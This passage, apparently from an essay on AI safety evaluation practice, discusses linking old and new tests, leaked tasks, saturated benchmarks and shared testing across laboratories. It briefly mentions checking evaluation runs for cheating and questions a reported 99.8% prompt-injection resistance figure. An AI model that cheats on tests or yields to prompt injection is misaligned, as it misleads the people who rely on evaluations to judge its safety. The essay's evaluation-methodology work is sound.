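Developers test new models under time pressure, and every extra test takes time. Some of the experts whom Staufer and colleagues interviewed described a conflict between careful evaluation and the wish to release quickly. But developers can do much of the work of connecting the old and new tests before the new model exists, by running older models on the new test as soon as it is built. Only the new model's run on the old test has to happen close to the release, and even that could follow a few weeks later if the result doesn't affect the safety decision.

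Automated tests also need only modest computing time. Feng and colleagues made 1,696 runs for each pairing of model and scaffold, which took an average of about 93 hours in total, or about half a day with eight runs at a time. Repairing old software and checking for cheating take longer. Cost is a much stronger objection to repeating uplift trials, which need new participants and expert graders each time. For those trials, developers could keep the instructions, time limits and grading rubric fixed, and have graders re-mark a few old protocols alongside the new ones.

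A stronger objection to keeping a test for years is that its tasks may leak, a risk that grows the longer the test circulates. Keeping the tasks private, as AISI does, reduces that risk but prevents outsiders from using them. A compromise is to keep most tasks private and publish an example, which Reed and colleagues consider much less risky than publishing the whole test. Developers can also compare new models' gains on old tasks with their gains on fresh tasks of similar difficulty. A much larger gain on the old tasks would suggest a leak.

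Some biological and cyber tests contain information that could help an attacker. This is a good reason to withhold the questions, but not the scores, which reveal almost nothing about the content. Reed and colleagues suggest that developers remove sensitive details, such as the name of a pathogen, from published examples. For details too sensitive to publish, they recommend letting an independent party check the full test and publicly confirm that it followed good practice.

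Old tests can also give false reassurance, because a hurried reader may conclude that nothing has changed when a new model matches its predecessor on an easy test. Dropping the test prevents that mistake but removes evidence that would help readers interpret the replacement. Developers can avoid the problem without losing that evidence by publishing the old score with a note that the test is saturated and giving the score no weight in the safety decision. After several generations of near-perfect scores, publishing the old score adds nothing, and developers can reasonably stop once suitable older models have taken the new test.

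Once a developer retires a closed model, outsiders can't run new tests on it, whatever their budget. Developers could keep a few old snapshots available to approved testers, choosing ones that score in the middle range on current tests. Testers could also use open-weight models. GLM-5.2, which matched Opus 4.6 on many hacking tasks, could serve as an anchor long after Anthropic withdraws Opus 4.6. But open models may have different strengths from closed ones, so a comparison that relies only on open models could misjudge how hard a new test is for Claude or GPT.

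### Every laboratory running every test

The blogger thezvi suggests in *GPT 5.5* that all laboratories should run every test that any of them runs. This would test each new model more broadly and let readers compare developers directly. It would also reduce the effect of one company dropping a test, because other laboratories would keep running it.

Results from one developer's test can already expose weaknesses in a rival's test. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.4 Thinking resisted 99.8% of attacks on its prompt-injection test. thezvi considered that figure far too high for a realistic test and contrasted it with the same model's result in Anthropic's card for Opus 4.7. He also noticed that OpenAI's charts showed GPT-5.5 Pro well ahead of GPT-5.4 Thinking but left out GPT-5.4 Pro, so readers could not tell how much the Pro version had improved. Shared testing alone would not fix that omission.

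One of his readers objected that each additional organisation with access to a test makes a leak into training data more likely. Some tests would also be hard to share. To share Monorepo-Bench, OpenAI would have to give competitors its internal code, and few developers would want to distribute detailed questions about biological weapons. The workload would also grow quickly, since each company would have to run every other company's tests on each release.

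Sharing the tasks would not guarantee comparable scores. Anthropic and CAISI both ran GPT-5.5 on ExploitBench, and their results differed by 13 points. Laboratories would also have to agree on the scaffold, the token budget, the number of attempts and the treatment of refusals, and make any later changes to these at the same time.

A small set of tests run by an outside company avoids several of these problems. On Irregular's CyScenarioBench, GPT-5.5 succeeded 26% of the time, up from 9% for OpenAI's previous model. Its score falls between those of Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, and neither developer had to share its own tests with the other. Irregular's tasks will also saturate, and the comparison will then depend on whether Irregular runs some of the same models on their replacements.
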